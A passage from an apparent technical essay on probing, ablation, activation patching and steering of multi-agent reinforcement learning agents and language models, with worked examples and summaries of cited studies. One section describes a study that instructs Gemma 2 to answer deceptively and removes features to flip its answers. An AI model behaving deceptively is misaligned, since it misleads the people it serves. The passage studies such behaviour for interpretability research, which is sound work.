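In the second row, no message reached its receiver, so signalling could not have increased rewards. The messages were still just as informative. Rewards also barely changed. In the smallest games, agents earned 1.43 with ordinary training and 1.42 when receivers got random messages. In a further experiment, agents that remembered the last five rounds and learned by an actor-critic algorithm showed the same pattern.

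The messages carried information about the actions because both outputs were linear readouts of the network's last hidden layer. For the policy to perform well, that layer had to make inputs calling for different actions linearly separable. Any other linear readout of the layer, even one with random weights, then tends to give different results for different actions. The message output therefore worked as an accidental probe, regardless of whether anyone used the message.

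The receivers ignored the messages because they didn't need them. When the researchers trained classifiers to predict the other agent's action, leaving out that agent's message hardly reduced accuracy, since the payoff matrices already showed what it was likely to do. Yet the weights connecting messages to the receiver's first layer were about as large as those for the payoffs. The receivers therefore seem to have taken in information about their partners that had little influence on their actions.

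In their survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) adopt the distinction and warn that a receiver can ignore even highly informative messages. They treat a high CIC as necessary and sufficient for positive listening. That is too strong for the version described here, which measures only a message's effect on the receiver's next action and would miss a message that changed only a later one. This limitation didn't matter in the main experiments, because the agents carried nothing over between rounds, but it would matter in a repeated donation game.

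### Training a network to predict its partner

Some designers deliberately put partner information into the network by adding an auxiliary loss that penalizes inaccurate predictions about other agents. Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent with four recurrent encoders. They trained each encoder to predict a different target: the other agents' next actions, their current observations, the future state of the game, or the agent's own future rewards. Another module combines the encoders' outputs into a single vector, which the policy receives along with its observation.

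The policy's training signal does not reach the encoders. If the policy has no use for the information an encoder has learned, training on reward can reduce the weight the combining module gives that information or make the policy ignore it, but the information stays in the encoder. A successful probe of the encoder therefore mostly confirms that the auxiliary loss worked.

The researchers trained an encoder only to predict the agent's own future rewards, then probed it with a linear classifier. In poker, a pursuit game and a foraging game, the classifier could identify the agent's opponent, and it was more accurate on the trained encoder than on an untrained copy. This supports the argument about critics, since learning to predict the agent's own rewards was enough to make the opponent's identity easy to decode.

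They also estimated that each encoder generally contributed between 10% and 45% of the combined vector. These estimates describe the policy's input, so they don't show how the policy responds to it. Their full agent usually matched or beat an agent with no model of its opponents, so something in the added vector probably helped, but the comparison can't show whether it was the opponent's identity. More information didn't always help, since an earlier method that predicts future states did worse in one version of the pursuit game than having no opponent model.

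### What the Overcooked agents carried

Mon-Williams and colleagues compared agents trained under three conditions, which helps show which of these explanations matter in practice. The agents play Overcooked, a cooking game with two subtasks, preparing ingredients and serving soup. A partner's speed at each subtask depends on how many steps it has to wait between actions.

All three agents learned by PPO. The first trained with varied partners and could tell its partner which subtask to do. The second could also direct its partner but trained with only one partner. The third trained with varied partners but had no control over them. The researchers recorded each agent with 46 partners in each of five kitchens, 20 times per pairing, and fitted linear probes to predict the partner's speed at each subtask. Each probe's input was the agent's hidden state, averaged from the start of the episode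 up to a given step.

At the first step, the probes did no better than probes fitted to random vectors. Their accuracy then rose in all three conditions. It was highest for the agent that had trained with varied partners and could direct them. It was lowest for the agent that could not direct its partners, lower even than for the agent that had trained with only one partner.

The demands of the task don't easily explain the single-partner result, because that agent had never needed to distinguish a fast partner from a slow one and its critic had no differences between partners to predict. More likely, the network retained traces of whatever it observed, or it tracked something useful that depends on the partner's speed, such as the soup's progress. An untrained network might show a similar rise, and the comparison with random vectors can't rule that out.

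The agent without control is evidence that the critic alone does not explain what probes find. Knowing its partners' speeds would have helped its critic predict returns, because fast partners produce more soup whether or not anyone directs them. Yet probes were least accurate on this agent. The researchers conclude that agents develop structured models of their partners when they can influence them, and the ordering of the three conditions fits that conclusion.

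But control over the partner changes the evidence an agent sees as well as its incentives. An agent that can switch its partner between subtasks can observe both speeds early and often. In the condition without control, the partner changed subtask only once, halfway through, so the agent had fewer chances to compare them. Some of the difference in probe accuracy may therefore come from the episodes rather than from what the network learned to remember. Researchers could check this by feeding the same recorded episodes to all three networks and probing each one.

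The agents' behaviour provides further evidence. Agents trained with varied partners delivered more soup with partners they had not met in training than agents trained with only one partner did, and they matched each new partner more closely to the subtask it did faster. When a partner with the opposite strengths took over halfway through an episode, soup production recovered in all three kitchens tested.

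None of these experiments altered the hidden state, so they leave open whether the agent uses the speeds that the probes recovered to allocate work. A much simpler rule could produce similar behaviour. The agent could leave its partner on a subtask while the partner makes progress, and switch it after five steps of inactivity. Under this rule, a partner that acts every two steps when preparing ingredients and every ten steps when serving would spend nearly all its time preparing. If its speeds were reversed, the rule would soon move it to serving. To follow the rule, the agent needs only to count the steps since its partner last acted. Its hidden state could still contain accurate estimates of both speeds, either as a by-product of processing observations or because its critic uses them, even if they never affect its actions.

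*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) separates decoding from behaviour more clearly. A probe could read from an Overcooked agent's internal layer whether its partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training. The researchers also tested whether the agent's actions depended on that stage, by comparing its average action probabilities with each kind of partner in the same kitchen state. Their measure is the mutual information between action and partner stage with the state held fixed, which resembles the CIC. In one kitchen, the agent tended to keep away from a partner from the early stage. The comparison is better evidence than a probe that the agent responds to its partner. However, the researchers varied the partner and not the internal layer, so they didn't show that the decoded information causes the response.

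### When the best action depends on the partner

Training favors policies that use a social variable to choose actions when that variable affects which action is best, not just how much reward to expect. Against partners with a fixed p, it affects only the expected reward. Against partners that respond to the agent, it can also affect which action is best.

Suppose that half of the training partners play tit-for-tat and half never give. Giving reduces the agent's reward by 1 now. A tit-for-tat partner responds with a gift worth 3 in the next round, or 2.7 after discounting, while the other kind gives nothing back. If w is the probability that the partner plays tit-for-tat, the expected value of giving is 2.7w − 1, which is positive when w is above 0.37. Tit-for-tat gives in the first round, so the agent can tell after one round which kind of partner it has. From then on, the best action depends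 on what the partner did, and an agent that learns to give only to partners that gave will get more reward.

Whether this works depends on the mix of partners. If partners that always give replace those that never give, they and the tit-for-tat partners will have identical records for as long as the agent keeps giving, because both give in every round. The agent can tell them apart only by refusing once and seeing what the partner does next. A partner that refuses in return is playing tit-for-tat, so the agent gets more reward by giving to it again. If the partner gives anyway, it will always give, so the agent gets more reward by refusing. An agent that learned this would causally use its partner's past contributions, but in the opposite direction to reciprocity.

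Incentives similarly affect whether agents use messages. Lazaridou and Baroni describe a study in which Cao and colleagues had agents negotiate over how to divide a set of items, using both formal proposals and free messages. Agents trained on their own reward coordinated only through the proposals, while agents trained on the pair's combined reward also learned to rely on the messages.

This kind of dependence makes it worthwhile for an agent to learn to use information about its partner, but doesn't guarantee that training will produce a policy that does. Mon-Williams and colleagues report that when they made the learning agent slower than in their main experiments, so that it presumably relied more on its partner, it struggled to learn an effective policy. When they made it faster, it learned a policy that did not depend on the partner's abilities. That faster agent would be a good subject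 for a probe, because any partner speeds found in its hidden state would be information it carries but doesn't use.

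## What happens when the information is removed from the network?

If a policy uses the information about its partner that a probe finds in its hidden state, removing that information should change the policy's actions. To test this with ablation, researchers delete part of the hidden state, or replace it with a value that carries no information about the partner, and run the rest of the network as usual. The result depends on which part they remove and what they replace it with.

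### Zero, average or random replacements

Zero ablation sets the chosen activations to zero, which isn't always a neutral value. In the reciprocator's memory, zero means the partner has never given. Mean ablation uses the average value over many recorded rounds. Against a partner that gives at random in half of all rounds, the average trace in a long game is 0.5. Resampling ablation draws the replacement from another recorded round, so every replacement is a value the network has produced.

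The table shows the reciprocator's probability of giving after "gave, gave, refused", when the trace is 0.375, and after "gave, gave, gave", when it is 0.875. In the last row, the replacement is one of these two traces, picked by a coin toss.

| Value in memory | After the refusal | After the third gift | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True trace | 0.378 | 0.818 | 0.440 | 0.598 |
| 0 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0 | 0.119 |
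| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Either trace, at random | 0.598 | 0.598 | 0 | 0.598 |

All three replacements eliminate the agent's response to its partner, but average giving falls by 0.48, by 0.10 or not at all, depending only on the replacement. Researchers who reported only the overall rate of cooperation could therefore conclude, for the same agent, that the partner's record matters enormously or not at all. Reward is also an unreliable measure, because erasing information an agent acts on can raise its reward. Researchers should instead measure the gap between how much the agent gives after a gift and after a refusal, with and without the ablation.

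The ignorer gives with probability 0.05 in every cell, so its gap is always zero. The payoff tracker, which stores the same number, would produce the same table as the reciprocator.

### Erasing a direction

When the trace lies along a direction that spans many units, researchers have to remove that direction. Given a probe with weights w, they can replace the hidden state h with its projection

h′ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w.

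To remove the information, we subtract the part of the network's activation vector h that lies along the probe's weight vector w. The resulting vector h′ satisfies w · h′ = 0, so the probe returns the same constant whatever the partner did.

One projection may not remove all the information about the partner. Suppose a hidden state has two units, one holding m + s and the other holding s, where m is the partner's trace and s measures how many rounds remain and is unrelated to m. The best probe subtracts the second unit from the first, so w = (1, −1). After the projection, both units hold s + m/2. The old probe fails, but a new one can still partly recover m from either unit, explaining 20% of the variance in m if m and s vary equally.

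Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) solves this by repeating the projection. Researchers fit a probe, project out its direction, fit a new probe to what remains, and continue until new probes do no better than guessing. In the example, the next projection removes the direction (1, 1) and leaves both units at zero, which erases the number of remaining rounds along with the partner's record. An agent that ignored its partner and gave according to the number of remaining rounds would now act differently, and someone looking only at its average giving might wrongly conclude that it had been using the partner's record.

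LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, does the job in one step and changes the hidden state as little as it can. Let μ be the average hidden state, c the list of covariances between each unit and m, and w the weights of an ordinary least-squares probe. Then

h′ = h − c [w · (h − μ)] / (w · c).

The square bracket is the amount by which the probe's estimate exceeds its average, and c / (w · c) is how much each unit typically changes when the estimate rises by 1. Removing that change leaves no unit that covaries with m, so no linear probe can predict m better than a constant guess. In the example, only the first unit covaries with m. LEACE replaces m in that unit with m's average and leaves s unchanged in both units.

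Both methods remove only what a linear probe can find. If the network stores the partner's last action in the product of two units, as in the earlier example of a failed probe, neither method will remove it, and a policy with another hidden layer could still use it.

### Amnesic probing

Researchers studying language models began using INLP to test whether a model uses the information it encodes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased grammatical properties from the representations that BERT passes to its word-prediction layer, then measured how many words BERT still predicted correctly. Before any erasure, BERT predicted about 94% correctly.

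| Property erased | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (%) | Words correct after erasure (%) | Words correct after removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Parts of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Parts of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Starts of phrases | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
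| Ends of phrases | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The last column is a control, needed because deleting enough of any representation will damage the model. For each property, the researchers removed an equal number of randomly chosen directions. Erasing coarse parts of speech lowered performance by 32 percentage points and the random removal lowered it by 4, so the erased directions mattered far more than random ones.

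Elazar and colleagues also count grammatical relations among the properties that BERT uses, but the 87-point drop is weaker evidence for this than it appears. Removing 738 random directions from BERT's 768-dimensional representation alone lowered accuracy by 82 points. In a version where BERT had to predict hidden words, accuracy was 4.67% after both the erasure and its random control, because hardly any of the representation remained.

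The random control doesn't show whether INLP erased other properties along with the intended one. To check, the researchers gave the correct labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrained its last layer. Accuracy recovered to 97.3% for coarse parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had also destroyed something the labels couldn't replace. Full recovery is a lenient standard, though, because adding labels and retraining raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points even when nothing had been erased.

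A probe could recover phrase boundaries with 83% to 85% accuracy, compared with about 59% for always guessing the most common answer. Yet erasing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much erasure reduced BERT's accuracy (p = 0.87). Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the phrase boundary result shows that a property can be easy to decode and still be unimportant to the task at that point in the network.

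BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, as the researchers suggest. Ablation at one layer tests only what the network does from that layer onwards. The result can also change with the input. When BERT had to predict hidden words, erasing the ends of phrases lowered its score by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for the random control.

### Which parts of a probe matter

A probe's direction can mix features that drive behaviour with features that don't. *Decodability is Not Causality* separates them with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature i has a fixed direction d(i) and a strength f(i) that varies with the input, so researchers can remove it by subtracting f(i) d(i) from the activations.

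The researchers instructed Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion parameters, to judge factual statements deceptively, answering "True" or "False". They ranked 16,384 features by their alignment, |w · d(i)|, with a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones. They also ranked the features by gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in a feature would shift the model toward one answer or the other. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. The researchers then removed different sets of 16 features and counted how many answers flipped.

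| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe, given how active they are | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the features best aligned with the probe shifted the probe's reading about three times as much as removing those high in both rankings, but flipped half as many answers. The size of the intervention can't explain why fewer answers flipped, because removing the aligned features also took away more of the activation vector (13.9% of its length against 5.7%). The difference in flipped answers was smaller on a held-out half of the data, but in the same direction. There, removing the features high in both rankings flipped 12.2% of answers, and removing those high only in the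 probe's ranking flipped 8.5%.

Removing the probe's entire direction flipped 18.1% of answers. The model therefore used the direction, but the probe's weights alone were a poor guide to which features within it mattered. This is a narrower finding than the paper's title suggests. It means researchers can't identify the units that drive an agent's giving by looking for the largest weights in a probe of its partner's record.

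Of the 90 answers that changed in one test on 800 statements, 86 went from "True" to "False". Subtracting a feature is a form of zero ablation, and it withdrew evidence for "True" just as zeroing the reciprocator's memory withdraws the partner's gifts. Removing more features didn't always change more answers. The share that flipped peaked at 31% with 96 of the 126 features high in both rankings removed, then fell to 10% with all 126 removed, because the lowest-ranked features pushed answers the other way. An experimenter who removed them all at once would have greatly underestimated their influence.

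### How ablation can miss real use

An agent's use of the information can also go undetected if the network holds a second copy of it. If a probe reads only a copy that has no effect on the agent's actions, projecting out the probe's direction doesn't change behaviour, even though the agent acts on another copy.

Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, found this kind of redundancy in BERT. They estimated that the first half of the units carried 2.2 nats (a unit of information) about each word's depth in the sentence's syntax tree, the second half 2.6, and both together only 2.7. A probe would therefore have found most of this information in either half.

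Tucker and colleagues' remedy was the dropout probe. During training, they hid a random portion of the probe's inputs in each batch, so it had to learn from every copy of the information instead of relying on one. They then adjusted BERT's activations until the probe's output matched a different reading of an ambiguous sentence. In one set of sentences, either "was" or "were" could fill a blank, depending on the reading. Adjustments guided by an ordinary depth probe had little or no effect on BERT's predictions for the blank, while those guided by a dropout probe had a much larger effect. They also found signs that some versions of BERT trained further for other tasks used syntactic information, including cases where an earlier method had found no such signs.

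They altered the information rather than erasing it, but the same problem affects any ablation that removes a single probe's direction. INLP offers more protection, since its next probe would find the second copy if a linear probe can read it, but it doesn't remove copies outside the vector it edits. An LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, carries two vectors from one step to the next, and erasing the partner's record from one may leave it in the other. Before concluding that an agent doesn't use the record, researchers should fit fresh probes, some of them nonlinear, to everything the rest of the network still receives.

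### How ablation can suggest false use

Ablation can also change behaviour by creating a hidden state that never occurs in play. Suppose an ignorer stores its partner's trace as h = 4 + m, which always lies between 4 and 5, and gives with probability

sigmoid(−2.94 + 2 max(0, 3 − h)).

In ordinary play, h is above 3, so the second term is zero and the agent gives with probability 0.05 whatever its partner does. Zero ablation sets h to 0 and raises this probability to 0.96. The stored value therefore appears to control the agent's giving, although no partner could cause this increase. Mean ablation sets h to about 4.5 and leaves the probability at 0.05.

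An average can also be abnormal: a unit that is always either 1 or −1, equally often, has an average of 0, which it never takes. Resampling avoids this but can still produce impossible combinations, such as a trace of 0.875 after the first round, when the trace can be no higher than 0.5. Drawing replacements from the same round of other episodes prevents that particular mismatch.

In the sparse-autoencoder study, the researchers confirmed that Gemma still answered "True" or "False" after every ablation. A similar check wouldn't reveal a broken reinforcement learning policy, because its network assigns probabilities to the available actions however badly an experimenter has disrupted it. Researchers can instead check how far the altered hidden states lie from recorded ones, and whether the agent still performs the parts of its task that don't involve the partner.

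### Memories that refill

In a recurrent agent, the timing of an erasure also matters. Suppose researchers set the reciprocator's memory to 0.5 once, after the third round. In the fourth round, the agent updates its memory to 0.75 if its partner gives or 0.25 if its partner refuses. It then gives with probability 0.73 or 0.27. The gap between the two probabilities is back to 0.46 after one round, even though the memory no longer holds any information about the first three rounds.

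A single erasure therefore tests only whether the agent uses older events. To test whether it uses the partner's record at all, researchers have to repeat the erasure at every step, after the network has taken in the latest observation and before the agent chooses an action.

Researchers must also decide whether the network carries the erased state forward. If they erase only the copy that goes to the action layer, the memory stays accurate, and the test isolates the effect on the decision. If they feed the erased state back into the memory, they also change everything the network would later have computed from that information. Over many steps, the hidden states may then drift away from the ones used to find the direction, and the projection may stop removing the information.

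In live play, the agent's altered actions also affect what its partner does next. A reciprocator with an erased memory may give less to a tit-for-tat partner, receive less in return and reach situations it would otherwise have avoided. Researchers can isolate the immediate effect by replaying recorded histories and comparing the agent's action probabilities in each round with and without the ablation. New episodes show the combined effect of the ablation and the partner's reaction to the agent's changed behavior.

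### Ablation in a chasing game

Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, used ablation on interacting agents. They recorded neural activity in pairs of mice, then applied the same analysis to ten pairs of artificial agents in a 10 × 10 grid. In each pair, one agent, the chaser, earned reward for colliding with the other, the explorer, and both earned reward for visiting new tiles. Each agent had its own 256-unit recurrent network, trained with PPO, and received its partner's location whenever the partner was within a 7 × 7 field of view.

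The researchers looked for directions in the two networks whose activity rose and fell together. They chose directions that maximised the covariance between the agents' activities, and called them shared dimensions. They then took the top ten in the chaser's network, as the columns of a matrix P, and removed them with

h′ = (I − PPᵀ) h

before the network computed its action. This is the projection described earlier, applied to ten perpendicular directions of length 1 at once. The researchers tested the altered chasers in new episodes, 100 for each pair, with 100 steps in each.

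The chasers collided with the explorers less often, kept them in view less of the time and stayed further away on average. All three changes were statistically significant, though the article's text doesn't include their size. As a control, the researchers removed 25 random components that didn't overlap with the ten shared dimensions but accounted for about as much variance. Removing these components did not significantly reduce the chasers' social behaviour.

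The experiment is good evidence that chasing depends on activity in these dimensions, but weaker evidence about what information they carry. Zhang and colleagues defined the dimensions by their covariance with the partner's network, without reference to any particular fact about the partner. The partner's behaviour explained more of the activity in the top shared dimension than in the network as a whole, but the ablation removed ten dimensions together. The chasers may have lost information about the explorer's location, its recent movements or something else that varies with them.

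The agents may also have lost some control over their own movements. Because a chaser's movements depend on the explorer it follows, the directions that encode the chaser's actions will tend to covary with activity in the explorer's network. Removing those directions could make the chaser move badly even if its network still encoded its partner's position. The random control matches the amount of variance removed, but not how much the removed activity affects movement. It would help to compare how many new tiles the chaser visited before and after the ablation, and to test whether its direction of movement still depended on the explorer's position.

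UCLA Health's announcement of the research, *Study finds parallels between biological and artificial intelligence social behavior*, presents the ablation as direct evidence that synchronised neural patterns drive social interaction. The experiment does not support so strong a claim. The researchers used synchrony to choose which activity to remove, but removing it both disrupted synchrony and deleted information, so they could not tell which loss made the chasers worse.

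Zhang and colleagues also found shared dimensions in agents playing Coins, a social dilemma in which taking a coin of the partner's colour earns 1 point and takes 2 from the partner. But they report the ablation only for the chasers, so their results don't show whether a Coins agent would stop responding to its partner's conduct if it lost the activity in those dimensions.

### Policies with named estimates

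Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, builds named variables into the network, which removes the need to search for directions. A concept bottleneck policy estimates facts chosen by its designer, such as which way a teammate is facing, and then uses those estimates to choose an action. Because each estimate has a known place in the network, researchers can overwrite it and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

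Grupen found that the drop in performance after overwriting agents' estimates distinguished policies that coordinated from policies that acted independently. In one coordinating pair, both agents relied heavily on their estimates of each other's orientation. In a game of capture the flag, one agent performed worse only when its estimates of the opposing attacker or its own team's flag were overwritten, so Grupen concluded that it had become a defender. Grupen identified another agent as an attacker because it interacted with both opponents and both flags and was strongly affected by the interventions.

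These experiments tie an effect to a named social variable more directly than the chasing experiment does. If overwriting an agent's estimate of its teammate's orientation reduces performance, the most natural explanation is that the agent was using that estimate. But the estimate may also carry other information, because training it to be accurate doesn't stop other facts from influencing it slightly. Overwriting it can also create a combination of estimates the policy has never encountered, such as a teammate facing a wall while holding an object it could have picked up only from the other side.

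The architecture limits what the results imply about other agents. A bottleneck makes the policy form estimates of its teammates and gives it a direct way to use them, while an ordinary recurrent policy might never learn to do either. Measuring performance also suits a shared task better than a social dilemma. In a donation agent, the bottleneck could instead contain an estimate of the partner's past contributions. Overwriting that estimate at every step and measuring the gap in giving would test whether the agent uses it, which overwriting an estimate of orientation cannot do.

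## What happens when the network is given a different partner's history?

Ablation removes the partner's record from the policy, while activation patching replaces it with a record copied from another run of the same network. Patching allows a more specific prediction than ablation. A reciprocator should give more when it receives a generous partner's record and less when it receives a stingy partner's. Damage to the network alone would be unlikely to produce both changes.

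### Patching a recurrent policy

Researchers need two episodes that differ only in what the partner did. They can script the partner, and they can force the agent to take the same actions in both episodes so that its own conduct doesn't differ too. They then take four steps:

1. Run the network through a source episode, in which the partner gave in all three rounds. Store the hidden state and the agent's probability of giving, π(source).
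2. Run it through a target episode, in which the partner gave twice and then refused. Record π(target).
3. Repeat the target episode, but after the third round replace all or part of the hidden state with the stored values.
4. Run the rest of the network as usual and record π(patched).

The share of the behavioural difference that followed the copied values is

R = [π(patched) − π(target)] / [π(source) − π(target)].

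R is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it makes the agent act as it did in the source episode. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (Dura, Öztürk and Tekir, 2026) applies the same ratio to a language model's preference for the correct answer.

The ratio breaks down when the two episodes produce nearly the same behaviour. For the ignorer, it is zero divided by zero. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), which traces what transformers infer about a partner's expertise, avoids this problem by discarding any comparison whose two baselines differ by less than 0.05, which removed 20.1% of them.

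If researchers copy the entire hidden state just before the network chooses an action, R must be 1, because the policy has no other input. This is a useful check on the code, but researchers learn nothing about the agent from it. Copying a whole vector is informative when the network has several, such as the memories of different layers, and the researchers want to know which one affects the action.

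Even then, the patch transfers everything the agent remembers about the episode. Suppose an agent stores both its partner's trace, m, and a trace of its own income, y, and gives with probability sigmoid(m + 3y − 2). In ordinary play the two traces are equal, so the agent behaves exactly like the reciprocator. Both traces end at 0.875 in the source episode and at 0.375 in the target episode.

| Copied from the source episode | Probability of giving | R |
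|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.38 | 0% |
| Partner's trace only | 0.50 | 28% |
| Income trace only | 0.73 | 80% |
| Both | 0.82 | 100% |

The last row might suggest a reciprocator, but the separate patches show that most of the agent's response passes through its income. (The two shares add up to more than 100% because the sigmoid is curved. Measured on the sum inside it, they are 25% and 75%.)

In a trained network, each quantity is more likely to lie along a direction than in a unit of its own. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, write a patch along a direction d of length 1 as

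h′ = h(target) + [d · h(source) − d · h(target)] d.

This gives the target state the source's value along d and leaves everything perpendicular to d alone.

Steering is simpler than patching and needs no second episode. The experimenter adds a chosen vector to the hidden state while the agent acts, h′ = h + αw, where w is often a probe's weight vector and α sets the strength. Because the experimenter chooses α, steering can move the state to values that never arise in play, whereas a patch moves it only as far as two recorded episodes differ along d.

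### The direction that predicts and the direction the policy reads

Steering with a probe's weights assumes that the direction that best predicts a variable is also the one that affects the action. This assumption can fail even when the probe predicts the variable very accurately.

Suppose a hidden state has two units, u and v, each holding the partner's trace plus independent noise. The noise variance is 1 in u and 0.25 in v, and the policy uses only u. The best probe weights are inversely proportional to the noise variances, so the weights on u and v are in the ratio 1 to 4. Scaled to length 1, the probe's vector is (0.24, 0.97). A unit step along it moves u by only 0.24 and mostly changes v, which has no effect on the action.

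| Direction | Effect of a unit step on u | Share of the difference in u that a patch transfers, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's weights, (1, 4) | 0.24 | 29% |
| Difference between average states, (1, 1) | 0.71 | 100% |
| The unit the policy reads, (1, 0) | 1.00 | 100% |

The probe would be only slightly less accurate without u. The error variance of its estimate of the trace is 0.2 with both units and 0.25 with v alone. A probe's accuracy therefore gives almost no indication of whether it has found the copy that affects the network's actions.

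*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives the general rule for a probe that separates two classes. Its best weights are

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference between the classes' average hidden states and Σ is the covariance of the hidden state within a class. In the example, Δμ points along (1, 1), and dividing by the noise variances turns it into (1, 4). The weights are a filter for extracting the variable from noise, while Δμ is how the network's state changes when the variable does.

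To compare the two kinds of direction fairly, the paper adjusts their strengths until both disturb a language model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. A study of a donation agent could match directions by how much they disturb decisions unrelated to the partner.

Researchers can also look for the directions that can most affect later computation before they fit a probe. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) does this in language models, restricting each probe to those directions. The restricted probes steered the models much better than ordinary probes did and were nearly as good at detecting the concept. They often performed about as well as the difference between averages.

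*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that even that difference has little useful effect when it doesn't line up with the weights that convert the hidden state into an output. In the language model Gemma-2-2B, steering on one family of tasks had an efficiency of 1.31 at layer 24 but 0.000 at layer 13, which is in the middle layers where steering is usually recommended. A failed attempt to steer an agent with one vector at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the agent ignores the variable.

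### Steering a puzzle-solving agent

Steering with probe vectors has worked well in at least one reinforcement learning agent. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 board. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. The agent's recurrent network had three layers and updated them three times before each move. Each layer's memory held 32 numbers for every square of the board.

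The researchers probed these numbers for two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. They took the labels, either of which could also be "never", from what the agent went on to do. The probes did far better than probes on the raw observation, and adding the numbers from neighbouring squares helped very little. The agent therefore seemed to store its plans square by square.

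For the causal test, Bush and colleagues designed two types of level, one with a short and a long route for the agent and the other with a short and a long route for a box. Without intervention, the agent chose the short route. The researchers added the probe's "never" vector to the squares of the short route at every step. They also added the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route until the agent or box had moved as intended. An attempt succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

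The experiment used 200 levels of each type, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs, and was repeated with five separately trained probes. Random vectors of similar length served as a baseline. The table gives the success rates.

| Layer steered | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
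| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well on the agent's route, but their success varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33 to 38 percentage points across the five sets. Some of them evidently made the agent less likely to take the short route. Testing only one random vector could have given a very misleading baseline.

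In further experiments, vectors that were too weak or too strong worked less often. Removing the "never" vectors reduced success much more for the agent's route than for the box's, so much of the control over the agent's path came from marking squares as places it would not go. The researchers also tried to steer the agent towards correct play in 200 levels that it never solved unaided, and report that its behaviour again changed in the expected way. This helps rule out the possibility that steering merely made the agent play worse.

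After the intervention, probes showed the agent planning to take the long route, which offers some further support. Only the changes on squares the researchers did not alter are informative, because adding a probe's vector to a square changes that probe's reading there regardless of what the network does.

Together, the experiments are strong evidence that this agent uses its representations of planned moves. But a planned move is about as close to an action as a variable can be, and the labels came from the agent's own later behaviour. A partner's record has to go through more computation before it affects a choice, and it may not have a vector as convenient as the one for "step left".

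Even in Sokoban, the best layer for reading a plan wasn't always the best for changing it. Bush and colleagues repeated the work on a ResNet, a network of 24 stacked blocks with no memory between moves. Steering was very successful at the first layer, although probes were more accurate at later ones. In a recurrent agent with nine layers, box routes were much easier to steer at layer 6 than at layer 8, where probes were slightly more accurate. Bush and colleagues suggest that the plan is present in several layers but that the network revises it in only one. Steering either network required vectors four times as large as those used on the original agent.

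### Information in one place and influence in another

The vision-transformer study described earlier, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a similar mismatch by patching. Its 12-layer network counts squares and rectangles in an image. The network has a set of activations for each position, plus a summary token that gathers information from the whole image and supplies the final answer.

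By the middle layers, probes could decode the count from the summary token with over 90% accuracy. Yet replacing that token with one from an image with a different count changed the prediction only when the replacement was made in the final layers. The paper tentatively attributes this to the middle layers still adding information from the objects' positions to the token. Information from the original image would then overwrite a replacement made there, much as a recurrent agent's memory refills after a single erasure.

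The mismatch was reversed at the objects' positions, where patches in the middle layers changed the predicted count even though probes recovered little about it. In one test, the researchers copied an object's activations from an image with two objects into an image containing only that object. The prediction rose from 1 to 2, although the patch added nothing visible.

A test with an image of three objects suggests why. Copying one object's activations from that image into an image containing only that object raised the predicted count from 1 to 2, but never to 3. The activations seem to have carried a rough signal about the rest of the image, which was enough to change the answer but too imprecise for a probe to recover the exact count. The same general pattern held across 20 pairs of images. An agent's memory could likewise contain a rough signal that its partner is generous, which influences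 its giving but predicts the contribution trace poorly.

### Injecting a belief about a partner's goal

Cao (2026) tried to extend the Sokoban method to a social variable in *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, an exploratory post on Cao's own blog. The result was mostly negative.

Two agents started at the bottom of a 9 × 7 grid and had to reach separate goals at the top through one of three corridors. Each agent saw its own goal but not its partner's, and both lost reward if they collided. They shared one set of weights and used a recurrent network like the one in the Sokoban study. A linear probe on an agent's memory predicted which corridor the partner would take. Its F1 score was 0.344 at the start, about chance level, and 0.903 by the fifth step.

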